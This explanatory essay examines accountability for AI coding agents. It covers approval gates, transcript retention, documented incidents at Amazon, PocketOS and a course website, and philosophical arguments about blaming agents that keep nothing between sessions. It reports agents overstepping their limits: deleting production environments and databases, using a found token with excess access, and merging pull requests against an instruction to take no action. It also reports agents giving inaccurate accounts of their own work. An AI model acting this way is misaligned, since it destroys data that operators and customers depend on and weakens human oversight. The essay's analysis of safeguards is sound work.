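# Accountability for AI agents' actions and the named human approver for irreversible production deployments

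## How does a change made by an AI agent reach production?

Accountability for AI agents' actions concerns who must explain, justify and bear the consequences of what an AI system does when it chooses some of its own steps. A coding agent is such a system that writes and runs software by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line. Software companies already let these agents write changes, test them and prepare them for release. Many still ask a person to approve deployment, the step that puts a change into production, meaning the live systems and data that users depend on. The effects of some deployments are too expensive or too slow to reverse. One safeguard for those deployments is a named approver, a single identified person who has the authority to refuse and whose decision is recorded.

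Agents now produce a large share of new software. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), an April post by chief executive Sundar Pichai, says 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, developers and agents submit proposed changes as pull requests, which stay open for checks and approval before they join the main version of the shared code. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), counted 110 million pull requests in September that began with an agent's draft. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

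Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and reported over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). Willison (2026) reproduces the company's chart in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. It shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September, so "over 30,000" looks like a peak day rather than a monthly average. The Google, GitHub and Anthropic figures count different things (code, pull requests, merges), and none of them measures how closely anyone reviewed the changes before approving them.

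### From request to live database

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to remove `tax_ref`, a seemingly unused column, from a customer database. No code in the company's main repository reads the column, but a quarterly tax report does, and its code is in a different repository.

The request opens a session, which is one run of an agent from its first instruction to its end. The agent searches the main repository for `tax_ref`, finds only the line that defines it, and concludes that nothing depends on it. It then writes a migration, a short script that alters the structure of a database. It can do all of this alone, though depending on the settings, the tool may pause and show the developer a permission prompt, which is a request to allow a single action such as running a command. This stage leaves behind a session log. According to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026),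 a modern tool can log the whole run: the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its replies, and each tool call with its arguments and results. Kainan and Hershman both work for the software company JFrog and are proposing their own record format, so they have an interest in finding gaps in existing records.

The next step is testing, which the agent can also do alone. The shared platform then runs the tests again on whatever the agent submits, and records the exact revision tested, when the run started and finished, and the result. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a real pipeline of this kind in detail. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that builds credit-analysis software, and the study covers the 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. From 7 October, the company's required checks included a "database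 migration round trip", which normally means applying a migration to a test database, reversing it, and confirming that the structure comes back. The `tax_ref` migration would pass that check because reversing it recreates the column, even though the recreated column is empty.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, again without help, and the platform records the account it used as the author. At Bashi AI, the agents had no accounts of their own and used those of the three engineers. Of the 786 merged pull requests, 229 carried an explicit marker of agent involvement. Another 428 had no marker and came from the account of Manji, the technical lead, so the author field alone credited them to Manji. Saved transcripts made it possible to check 342 of these, and an agent session had opened 330 of them.

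The pull request now reaches an approval gate, which a change cannot pass until someone or something with authority accepts it. Bashi AI's rule required a passing check and one approval from an account other than the author's. In the column example, a colleague of the developer opens the pull request and sees a deleted line, a short migration and a row of green ticks, but nothing that points to the other repository. If the colleague approves, the platform stores the account, the revision, the decision and the time. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) notes that such an entry "does not record what that party understood."

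Whether a person must act at this gate depends on the product and its settings. Farrag and Saber read the documentation of four coding agents and found that two require a person to act before a merge. The documentation for the third describes an agent approving changes below a risk threshold that a human configured once, and for the fourth only advises a check. Even a rule that assumes a human approver may be satisfied without one. From 3 October, every merge into Bashi AI's main branch, except those by bots that update dependencies, had a valid approval from a second account. In 71 of those 263 merges, an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through the lead's account. According to Manji, some of these approvals carried the lead's own decision and others he had left to the agents, but no record distinguishes them.

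Merging adds the change to the main version of the code. An agent with the right credentials can do this with one command, and the platform records which account merged and when, but not on whose instruction. A written instruction is weak protection against an unwanted merge. On 19 August a Bashi AI agent told to research, report and take no action merged two pull requests anyway, and the team found out from a routine query. Branch protection, a platform setting that blocks a merge until the change is approved and passes its checks, now stops unapproved merges into main. It would not stop an agent from merging an approved change that it had been told to leave alone.

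Many companies then put the change on staging, a test copy of production that usually holds sample data. The migration runs there, the application starts, and no error appears, because the quarterly report is not due and may not run on staging at all. GitHub lets a company require approval from named reviewers before deployment, so a person may be asked to approve the change again. Other companies have no separate approval step for deployment. At Bashi AI, any push to the production branch deployed automatically, so the approval on the release's pull request was the last check. The deployment log records the revision, the time and the account that triggered the deployment.

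The production database then drops the column, which deletes every customer's tax reference. A backup may or may not restore them.

### What is left when the session ends

The session that wrote the migration may have ended days before deployment. Running a session does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that generate its behaviour, so they hold no trace of `tax_ref` or of the search that missed the tax report. The same weights are also used in many other sessions for other customers.

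The repository's history preserves the change, along with its pull request, approval and check results. That history is good evidence of what changed but not of how the change came about. Kainan and Hershman point out that it omits which model the agent ran on, which tools it called and what it did along the way.

Those details are in the transcript, if someone has kept it. Claude Code, the agent that Bashi AI used, deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could trace agents' commands only from mid-September onward. In the column example, if the deployment happens on 6 October and the tax report next runs on 2 January, the transcript is deleted in early November, about two months before anyone has a reason to read it.

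Memory files, which are notes that later sessions can load, last longer. Teams use them to carry lessons forward. Bashi AI wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents in under three weeks. Of these, 35 existed only as text, with no mechanism to enforce them, and a later session would see them only if someone gave it the file. In the column example, a memory file might well contain the line "removed unused column `tax_ref`", which would preserve the mistaken conclusion but not the search that produced it.

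The model's working context, which consists of the instruction, the files it had opened, the search results, its own notes, and the computation it was running over all of them when it wrote the migration, does not survive. A full transcript preserves much of the text, and a developer can load it into a new session and ask for an explanation, but the new session works from the log, much as a human investigator would. Running the original request again doesn't recover the context either, because, as Kainan and Hershman note, the same request can take a different path the next time. They describe the session as ending with "no colleague to ask about the change", and they treat it as obvious that "you can't hold an ephemeral process accountable". Their description is accurate for a tool like the one in the example, but their conclusion needs an argument. Part of the difficulty is that people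 use "accountable" interchangeably with several other words when something breaks.

### Being responsible, and answering for it

Something is causally responsible for the lost data if it helped cause the loss. The agent's migration did, and so did the developer's request, the colleague's approval and the company's habit of keeping report code in a separate repository. Causal responsibility doesn't require a mind, so even a failing disk can have it.

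To be morally responsible, a person must also have been able to understand what they were doing and to act differently, because only then is their conduct open to moral assessment. A developer who knew that other repositories read the customer database, and did not mention it, may be morally responsible.

Blame is a response to someone, such as resentment or a reprimand, that treats them as at fault. It does not always match moral responsibility. The team may forgive the developer who is responsible, or may blame the colleague who approved the change even though nothing available to that colleague could have revealed the problem.

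Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. The company may owe its customers money for the missing tax references even if no individual there did anything wrong.

The definition of accountability most used in writing on governance comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. In Farrag and Saber's summary, the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum has the right to question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, an actor is always accountable to a particular forum. For the lost column, the forum might be an internal incident review, an auditor, a customer or a court, each with different questions and powers.

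Under the definition, whoever fills the role of actor must also meet two separate requirements. They must be able to give their reasons when asked, which is the part of accountability called answerability, and they must be able to face consequences. A transcript, if one survives, can serve as evidence for the forum, but it cannot fill the role of actor because it has no conduct of its own to justify and cannot face consequences.

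Farrag and Saber examined how much of this relation a software platform captures. For each of nine events in the life of a change, from task assignment to deployment, they looked for who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. The forum does not appear in this material. On the actor's side, the vendors' terms make the user responsible for checking an agent's output, and the platforms log events such as approvals and merges, but no record in the documents Farrag and Saber collected shows that anyone carried out the check.

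On 2 January the tax report fails because the column was in use and its data are gone. The company convenes a review, but it is unclear whom it can ask why the column was removed. The developer can explain why the column looked like clutter, but did not run the search and never saw its results. The colleague can describe what an approval usually involves, but may remember little about this one. If the agent ever wrote down an explanation of its choice, it was lost with the transcript in November. A new session would run on the same weights, but its only record of the old session would be a line in a memory file.

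## Who was held responsible when agents damaged production systems?

The `tax_ref` deletion is invented, but companies have had to explain real incidents. Four are publicly documented well enough to compare: an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, a week of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the deletion of a start-up's database in April 2026, and the destruction of an engineer's course website. Much of the public record comes from people with their own interests to protect. Amazon sells the coding agent in the first case, and the hosting company in the third wants customers to connect agents to its service.

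### Amazon's cost tool

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool called Cost Explorer went down for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times for a report in February. Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, use the tool to see what they are spending. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and software that the service runs on.

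Employees told the newspaper that Kiro could carry out that plan because AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person running them. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The change did not need a second person's approval, as a change like this normally would have.

Amazon pointed out, and repeated in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes the settings. This defence does not establish whether the engineer accepted a prompt or had turned prompts off. The difference does not matter much, because the prompt goes to the person who started the task and so cannot provide a second opinion.

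Nobody reported any lost data. Amazon described a "brief service interruption" to one service in one of its 39 regions and said it received no customer inquiries about it.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the cause. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and called the results "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error" and said that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could cause the same problem with any tool or manual action. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its public statement that the agent had deleted anything.

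Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about whether AWS had had an earlier AI-related outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the other one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day after the report appeared, Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". The two replies are compatible if the other event hit an internal system, but Amazon did acknowledge in the first that another event had occurred.

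Amazon's explanation covers how the deletion was possible, but not why anyone or anything chose to delete a live environment. An engineer with the same permissions might well have tried something milder. "User error" is also a loose description of a misconfigured role, since the person who uses a role often didn't set it up. If the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, an administrator may have made the mistake. Using an agent also wasn't purely the engineer's idea. According to the Financial Times, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did.

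Afterwards Amazon trained staff and introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget, "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review." Amazon's wording could mean that a colleague reviews the request for access or each action taken with it. Under the first reading, a colleague could approve an engineer's access for an afternoon without reviewing a deletion that the agent proposes an hour later.

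### Amazon's shopping site

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two of them. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents named Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as part of the cause. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage of nearly six hours.

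In a public statement, Amazon acknowledged an AI tool's involvement in only one incident, probably the one on 2 March. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". By this account, the tool needed no access to production because the engineer already had it. Amazon said none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

The missing approval is clearest on 5 March, when someone deployed a change to production without going through the company's formal documentation and approval process. In the wiki incident, Amazon complained that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

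Engineers could restore the site, but they could not recover abandoned orders from a backup. Some of those shoppers presumably returned later, so 6.3 million overstates the lasting loss.

Amazon's internal and public explanations differed. A briefing note for a meeting on 10 March, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among its features. Roytburg reports that the reference to generative AI disappeared from the document before the meeting. In public, Amazon blamed the outdated wiki and user error. The note and the public denial could both be right, because the denial covers outages "over the course of a week", whereas the note was about a pattern that went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to the documents NDTV describes.

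#### Does the senior sign-off rule still stand?

According to the same Financial Times report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. This was the detail other outlets picked up most. The newspaper attributed the requirement to the briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology. Amazon said in its statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were "false".

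The evidence is better for a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Treadwell called it "controlled friction". Under the reset, two people had to review an engineer's work before any change, the engineer had to use the internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system checked the change against Amazon's reliability rules. Both accounts may be true if the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not an AI had helped. Amazon would then have tightened approval without adding a rule specifically for AI users.

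Treadwell described the measures as temporary, and the 90-day reset that began in mid-March was due to end in mid-June. There is therefore no good basis for calling senior sign-off Amazon's current policy, and it is unclear whether the two-reviewer requirement continued after the reset. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Amazon revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. That looks like a retreat from counting AI use, but it does not concern who must approve a change.

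A rule that applied only to AI-assisted changes would also have been hard to enforce. Many agent-written pull requests at Bashi AI carried no marker, and reviewers at Amazon would have needed a way to tell which changes the rule covered. Requiring two reviewers for every change to an important system is cruder, but nobody can avoid the requirement by failing to mention that they used AI.

### PocketOS

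PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for the company in its staging environment. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

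The agent got its access from a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. A token is a string that lets a program act on an account, much as a password lets a person. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it gave control over everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Crane says he did not know this and would never have stored the token if he had.

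The token could be used to delete the production volume without anyone's approval. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried them out immediately. The agent's standing instructions warned against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the sentence Crane quotes is about commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, so it applied to a storage volume only by analogy. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", which holds whether or not the warning covered storage volumes.

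The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote his account while he still believed that the newer data might be gone for good. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, reports that the company then recovered the database and that the customer was "back up with all their data". Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The data loss was reversible, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway could not yet tell Crane whether recovery was possible, which was too late for a rental desk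 with customers waiting on Saturday morning.

Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and contacted a lawyer. He put off the question of whether the model or its developer shared the responsibility. Abdelwahab pointed to the token, which had "the maximum access possible", and to the agent, which had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He also conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious, and that its API had lacked the delay built into its dashboard. Tom's Hardware read this as an admission of some culpability.

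Crane says that customers could not limit what a token was allowed to do, but Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed. The types he lists restrict a token to a workspace, a project or an environment, but not to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. The only exception is a separate login scheme meant for outside apps. A token for production domains might therefore have been able to delete production storage even if PocketOS had picked the narrowest type.

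When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane published the reply as a confession. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, then announced that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data. Neither admission shifted the burden to the agent. In the PocketOS case, Railway recovered the data and Crane dealt with the customers, while Antipov's lesson for the developer was about the consequences of unrestricted permissions.

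Railway's main new control delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them. Backup deletions are also delayed. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or email to a person, which is closer to having an approver.

### One engineer's course website

Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website when the agent began to destroy the site's live network, services and database, which held years of course data (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Grigorev had made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, so his automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

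The agent could both prepare and carry out the changes. Claude Code lets users require permission for particular actions, but Grigorev had let the agent run the whole job. He eventually recovered the data with help from AWS support.

He blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He advised other developers to build such safeguards into their work.

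### Where the blame went

In two of the four cases, some of the blame fell on how a person had configured access. Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage entirely to this, and Railway gave it as part of the explanation for PocketOS. Grigorev's case is similar, since a set-up mistake gave the automation wrong information and he had given the agent broad freedom to act. The retail incidents involved different mistakes. An engineer showed poor judgement in trusting the wiki advice, and whoever deployed the change on 5 March skipped a procedure. Every explanation includes some human error, and none of the parties blamed the model alone.

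The four publicised accidents show how much an explanation depends on who gives it, though they cannot show how common such cases are in general. Amazon, which runs the systems and sells the agent, blamed users. Crane, a customer of two vendors, blamed the vendors. Railway divided the fault between a customer's token and its own design. Only Grigorev, who had no employer or customer to answer to in the matter, blamed himself first. Amazon's "user error" explanation has some features of what researchers call the "moral crumple zone", the risk that the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

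It is still reasonable to concentrate on access, because a company can withhold permission to delete without predicting every harmful route an agent might take. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that "can drift". If that is right, broad permissions are more dangerous when given to an agent than to an engineer, and Amazon's remark that any tool could have caused the outage understates the difference.

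But the people who configured the access may not have been morally responsible for what followed. Crane did not know what his token could do. Amazon's engineer had broader permissions than "expected", which suggests that the people responsible for them did not know their extent either. Their choices helped cause the damage, but Amazon and Railway deserve the strongest criticism because they designed systems in which such a mistake was easy to make and hard to see.

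### What a named approver would have changed

The Cost Explorer outage is the case where a named approver would most likely have helped. A plan to delete and recreate a live environment is short and alarming, so a colleague who knew the service could have questioned it without reading any code. But the approver would have needed to see the plan before the agent acted, and access controls would have had to stop the engineer's role from proceeding without approval.

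Amazon already had an approval process for the change that took the site down on 5 March. Naming an approver would have achieved nothing unless the deployment system also blocked unapproved changes. The wiki incident is harder to judge, because a senior engineer might have known that the page was out of date or might have relied on it too. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch such errors, since one accident isn't enough evidence.

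Grigorev was the only person available to approve his own deployment. A pause before the deletion would have given him a chance to notice that the deletion list included the production database. But he had set up the laptop himself and had no reason to suspect it, so the pause would have helped only if he had still read the list carefully. A second engineer would have read it without that confidence, but many small projects do not have a second engineer.

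The usual approval step would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent never opened a pull request or started a deployment. It was working on staging and reached production through a token it found. For a person to have had the chance to stop it, Railway would have had to require approval for the deletion itself, as Crane wanted.

Railway's 48-hour delay protects against the same accident but relies less on an approver recognising the mistake beforehand. Someone only has to notice it in time, and Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The delay would not have prevented Amazon's lost orders, because a faulty change to a checkout page does damage as soon as it is live, and shoppers leave before anyone can undo it.

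## Can an AI that keeps nothing between sessions be blamed?

Kainan and Hershman's claim that nobody can hold "an ephemeral process" accountable still needs an argument. Written out in full, that argument has four premises:

1. People direct blame and sanctions only at whoever acted.
2. Blame and sanctions work only by getting the actor's reasons, imposing a cost on the actor, or changing what the actor does later.
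3. Each of these needs the actor to be there afterwards.
4. The session that acted is gone.

If the premises are true, blame for what the agent did has no target. The agent lacks persistence, meaning that the same agent, with its memory and interests, does not continue from one session to later ones. The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. The word "only" makes the first two premises strong claims, and the last premise assumes that the session is what acted.

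### Locke's "forensic" person

In 1694 the English philosopher John Locke, in *Of Identity and Diversity*, called "person" a "forensic term", a word for deciding who did something and who deserves reward or punishment for it. He held that a person extends as far into the past as their consciousness of past actions. By this account, if Socrates awake was never conscious of what Socrates asleep thought, punishing the waking man for it would be as unjust as punishing one twin for what the other did.

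Locke also imagined a single body with two consciousnesses, one by day and one by night, that could not communicate. He counted them as two persons, even if they shared a soul. Two sessions that run on the same weights fit this description well, with the weights in place of the soul. On Locke's view, sharing weights does not make a session in January answerable for a column that another session removed in October.

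Locke had to explain why courts punish a man for something he did while drunk and cannot remember. He answered that the court has proof of the act, but the defendant cannot prove that he has forgotten it. This argument gives much less support to blaming a later AI session for what an earlier one did, because a company can check exactly what text the later session received.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, some scholars think Locke meant memory by "consciousness", though he wrote little about what consciousness is. Either way, he reserved the word "person" for intelligent agents capable of a law, and of happiness and misery. Even a perfect memory would therefore not make an agent a person in his sense if the agent had no capacity for happiness or misery.

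### Is the session the thing that acted?

The model's weights still exist after a session ends, and so does the product, with its name, standing instructions and permissions. If either is the actor, it is still there to be blamed.

In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy leans towards blaming the specific instance, meaning the one running copy of a large language model (LLM) that made the choice, because a model's identity is loose and it carries little or no memory between conversations. He compares blaming one instance for another's action to blaming him for what a copy of himself did in a parallel branch of the universe. He would accept responsibility for the copy's actions if the branch were very similar to his own, but not if it had split off long ago. By that standard, two sessions given the same request minutes apart might share responsibility,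 but a session working for another customer would not.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that there is a stable agent to identify. They separate continuity, which is staying the same agent through one run, from persistence, which is staying the same across runs. Four properties of language models threaten both. A model keeps no record of one exchange for the next. Its output is sampled from probabilities, so the same request can produce different results. Small changes in wording can greatly change its behaviour. It receives everything as text, including the description of the agent it is supposed to be.

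Perrier and Bennett argue that a memory store reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because the model is never updated and only reads more text. Two agents can run on the same model with overlapping memories, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Perrier and Bennett also answer the objection that people and companies vary too. They say a person persists however anyone describes them and a company persists through reliable legal practice, but an agent has neither basis for persisting.

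Perrier and Bennett (2025) then tried to measure the instability in *Agent Identity Evals*. They gave simulated agents a name, a role and other attributes, put them through conversations and checked what they still reported about themselves. In all five experiments, the agents scored zero for identifiability, the measure of whether they stated their assigned name and role. Scores for persistence, which compared self-descriptions across sessions, were perfect in three experiments and zero in two.

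These results are weak evidence about current coding agents because they come from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Perrier and Bennett also caution that a score of zero does not mean a total lack of identity, since a looser matching rule could change the score. A perfect persistence score would not establish that one agent had continued, because the score measures likeness, and identical twins would do well on it.

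*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that an AI product's persona can last even though the processes that generate its words keep ending, because the surrounding software stores the persona's history and feeds it back. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes systems that carry more than a persona from one task to the next. They keep memory, permissions and commitments, so it is false to say that nothing survives between their sessions.

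For the agent that removed `tax_ref`, though, timfduffy's choice seems right, because only that session had the search results and drew the wrong conclusion from them. But suppose the developer notices the mistake while the session is still open. The agent is present, can answer questions, and can change what it does next, so by the argument's standard nothing prevents blaming it. Yet most people would find a reprimand typed into the open session no more meaningful than one typed into a new session the next day. If so, the session's ending cannot be the main reason people hesitate to blame the agent.

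### Reputation and punishment

Blame usually comes with consequences, and Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, explain in detail why consequences have so little effect on agents. They write about reputation, which helps strangers decide whether to trust each other. An online seller who cheats gets bad ratings and loses sales, and so has a reason to improve. Hu and colleagues argue that reputation works this way only under eight conditions, and that humans mostly meet them because each of us has one body that lasts, suffers and cannot easily duplicate itself.

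They identify four features of agents that break the process. An agent's operator can replace any of its parts, including its weights, instructions, tools and memory, without changing its name. A new prompt can change its persona, making the same weights behave very differently. Any notes it keeps sit in a separate store that an operator can wipe or an attacker can falsify. Agents are also easy to copy, so an identical agent can replace a punished one within seconds.

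| Condition for reputation | What it requires | Features that undermine it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party still exists at the next dealing | Replaceable parts, cheap copies |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
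| Memory | The rated party and the community both retain what happened | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Observability | Others can see the conduct or hear of it reliably | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Sanction sensitivity | Losing standing hurts enough to alter conduct | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, cheap copies |
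| Social learning | Others adjust after seeing someone punished | Detachable memory, cheap copies |

Of the four features, only detachable memory concerns what happens between sessions. An agent that remembered everything would still have replaceable parts and a changeable persona, and would still be easy to copy, so this case is broader than the argument from non-persistence. Parts of it are also weaker. An operator that can swap an agent's parts may not do so, and a company may be able to keep its coding agent on one model version with one set of instructions. Observability looks like the least serious problem, since a full tool log shows more of a coding agent's conduct than most employers see of an engineer's. Hu and colleagues also treat Perrier and Bennett's zero scores as direct confirmation of their own view, though the scores reflect only one small model's failure to repeat its name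 and role.

Hu and colleagues extend the case from reputation to punishment by examining four justifications that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out. They argue that deterrence fails because an agent carries no fear from one session to the next. In their "virtual jail" example, someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. Retribution fails if the agent cannot suffer. Incapacitation, which means preventing the offender from acting again, fails because deleting one instance does not prevent anyone from starting another. Rehabilitation fails because operators retrain the model, which Hu and colleagues consider a technical process rather than moral growth.

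Persistence matters for deterrence and rehabilitation, but hardly for retribution or incapacitation. Retribution requires an agent that can suffer, whether it lasts for years or only a short time. A company that has sole control of a model's weights can incapacitate the model by withdrawing it from every customer, but no one can do this if the weights are public.

Hu and colleagues take their title from dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in recall. They argue that giving an agent a reputation is like giving a credit score to someone with this disorder, because the score stays with the name while the behaviour may change from one dealing to the next. They describe three approaches to liability for people with the disorder. A court can treat each personality as a responsible person, treat the personalities as symptoms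 with no responsibility of their own, or hold the body responsible whichever personality was in control. Courts have not settled on one. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because they lack even a shared body.

The analogy is good evidence of how much the law assumes a continuous self, but weaker evidence that accountability collapses without one. A court that cannot decide which personality acted must still decide what to do with the person in front of it, whereas a court faced with a coding agent's mistake can turn to the companies involved. Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear consequences. They worry more about longer chains of delegation, in which the responsible human understands and controls little, and about agents that nobody owns.

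### Correction without punishment

Improving an AI's later conduct does not require it to remember the session that went wrong. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, objects to the popular line that "a computer can never be held accountable", which seems to come from an old IBM presentation. He thinks people who repeat it mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees but thinks this matters little, because social punishment is only a means of improving behaviour or preventing harm, and often a clumsy one. Engineers can monitor a computer constantly, inspect it after a failure and reprogram it. Masley notes that treating people this way would work better than punishing them but would also be totalitarian.

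There is a strong objection to the premise that changing later conduct requires the actor to be there. A model's developer can train against a type of mistake and so change every later session, even though none of them took part in the session where the mistake was made. The company that lost its tax references probably cannot retrain the model, but it can remove the agent's ability to drop columns or add a check that searches every repository. Both measures would constrain later sessions that have no record of the incident. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend that operators constrain and monitor agents in advance.

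Masley's use of the word "accountable" is harder to accept. When a manufacturer recalls a car with faulty brakes, the brakes improve, but nobody has held the brakes to account. Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and reprogramming involves neither. Reprogramming also suggests more precision than engineers have with trained models. A commenter on Masley's post observed that an engineer can trace a conventional program's decision to a line of code, but nobody can do this with a trained model, so it is harder to be confident that a fix will hold.

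### Asking a new session about an old action

The same reader suggested that people might use "accountable" to mean able to explain a decision afterwards. The reader wrote that a human driver's memory of an accident may be partly reconstructed but is based on thinking that happened, whereas an AI would produce a plausible story unconnected to its actual computation.

Suppose the company in the column example had saved the full transcript, so that a new session could consult it in January. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) explains why even a complete log may not show why an agent acted as it did. Vispute and Kadam work at Oracle's cloud business and, like Kainan and Hershman, are promoting their own record format, but their example is persuasive by itself.

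In one example, an agent investigates a failed database connection. In one run it checks the listener, the program that accepts incoming connections, because it plans to examine the system layer by layer. In another it checks the listener because the letters "TNS" in the error message pointed there. The tool call and saved state at that step are the same in both runs. The model's written replies may reveal the reason, omit it or contain a rationalisation instead. Vispute and Kadam claim only that nobody can recover the reason faithfully and consistently across many runs unless the system recorded it at the time.

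The search for `tax_ref` has the same ambiguity. The agent looked only in the main repository. It may have assumed that no other code used the database, or it may have treated other repositories as outside the task. The company would need to give the agent better information about its systems to prevent the first mistake, and a clearer instruction to prevent the second. Even if the company had protected the transcript against tampering, a new session would still have to infer from it which mistake the agent had made.

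Human recall differs in kind, because a person can remember things that aren't in the records. The developer may remember a conversation about which repositories mattered, even though nobody wrote it down. The new session has only the records. The human account still isn't always more reliable, since people forget and invent things, and a developer who remembers nothing will also read the pull request and guess.

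A company can also give an agent the original request a hundred times, which it cannot do with an employee, and change one detail of the instruction to see when the search widens to other repositories. These tests would show what tends to cause the mistake, though not what caused it in October.

Keeping the original session open would have helped less than it might seem. Vispute and Kadam warn that the reasons an agent reports for its own work may not reflect how it made the decision. No log can verify those reasons, though Vispute and Kadam can check the actions an agent reports against an independent log. In one type of error they describe, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its query had gone to Ashburn.

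### Responsibility for what one cannot remember or did not do

People usually remain responsible for things they have forgotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* reports a common view that responsibility does not require direct memory, so amnesia from drunkenness, trauma or repression should not prevent us from holding someone responsible. If an amnesiac who can't explain an act is still to blame for it, perhaps a later session of an AI is also to blame for what an earlier session did.

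A new session resembles a person who has lost the memory of one night. The person keeps their character, skills and general knowledge, and a new session on the same weights keeps much the same abilities and tendencies as the old one, without any memory of what happened. But the person with amnesia is still one person, whereas the same weights may be running thousands of sessions for other customers, and nothing makes any one of them the continuation of the session that removed the column.

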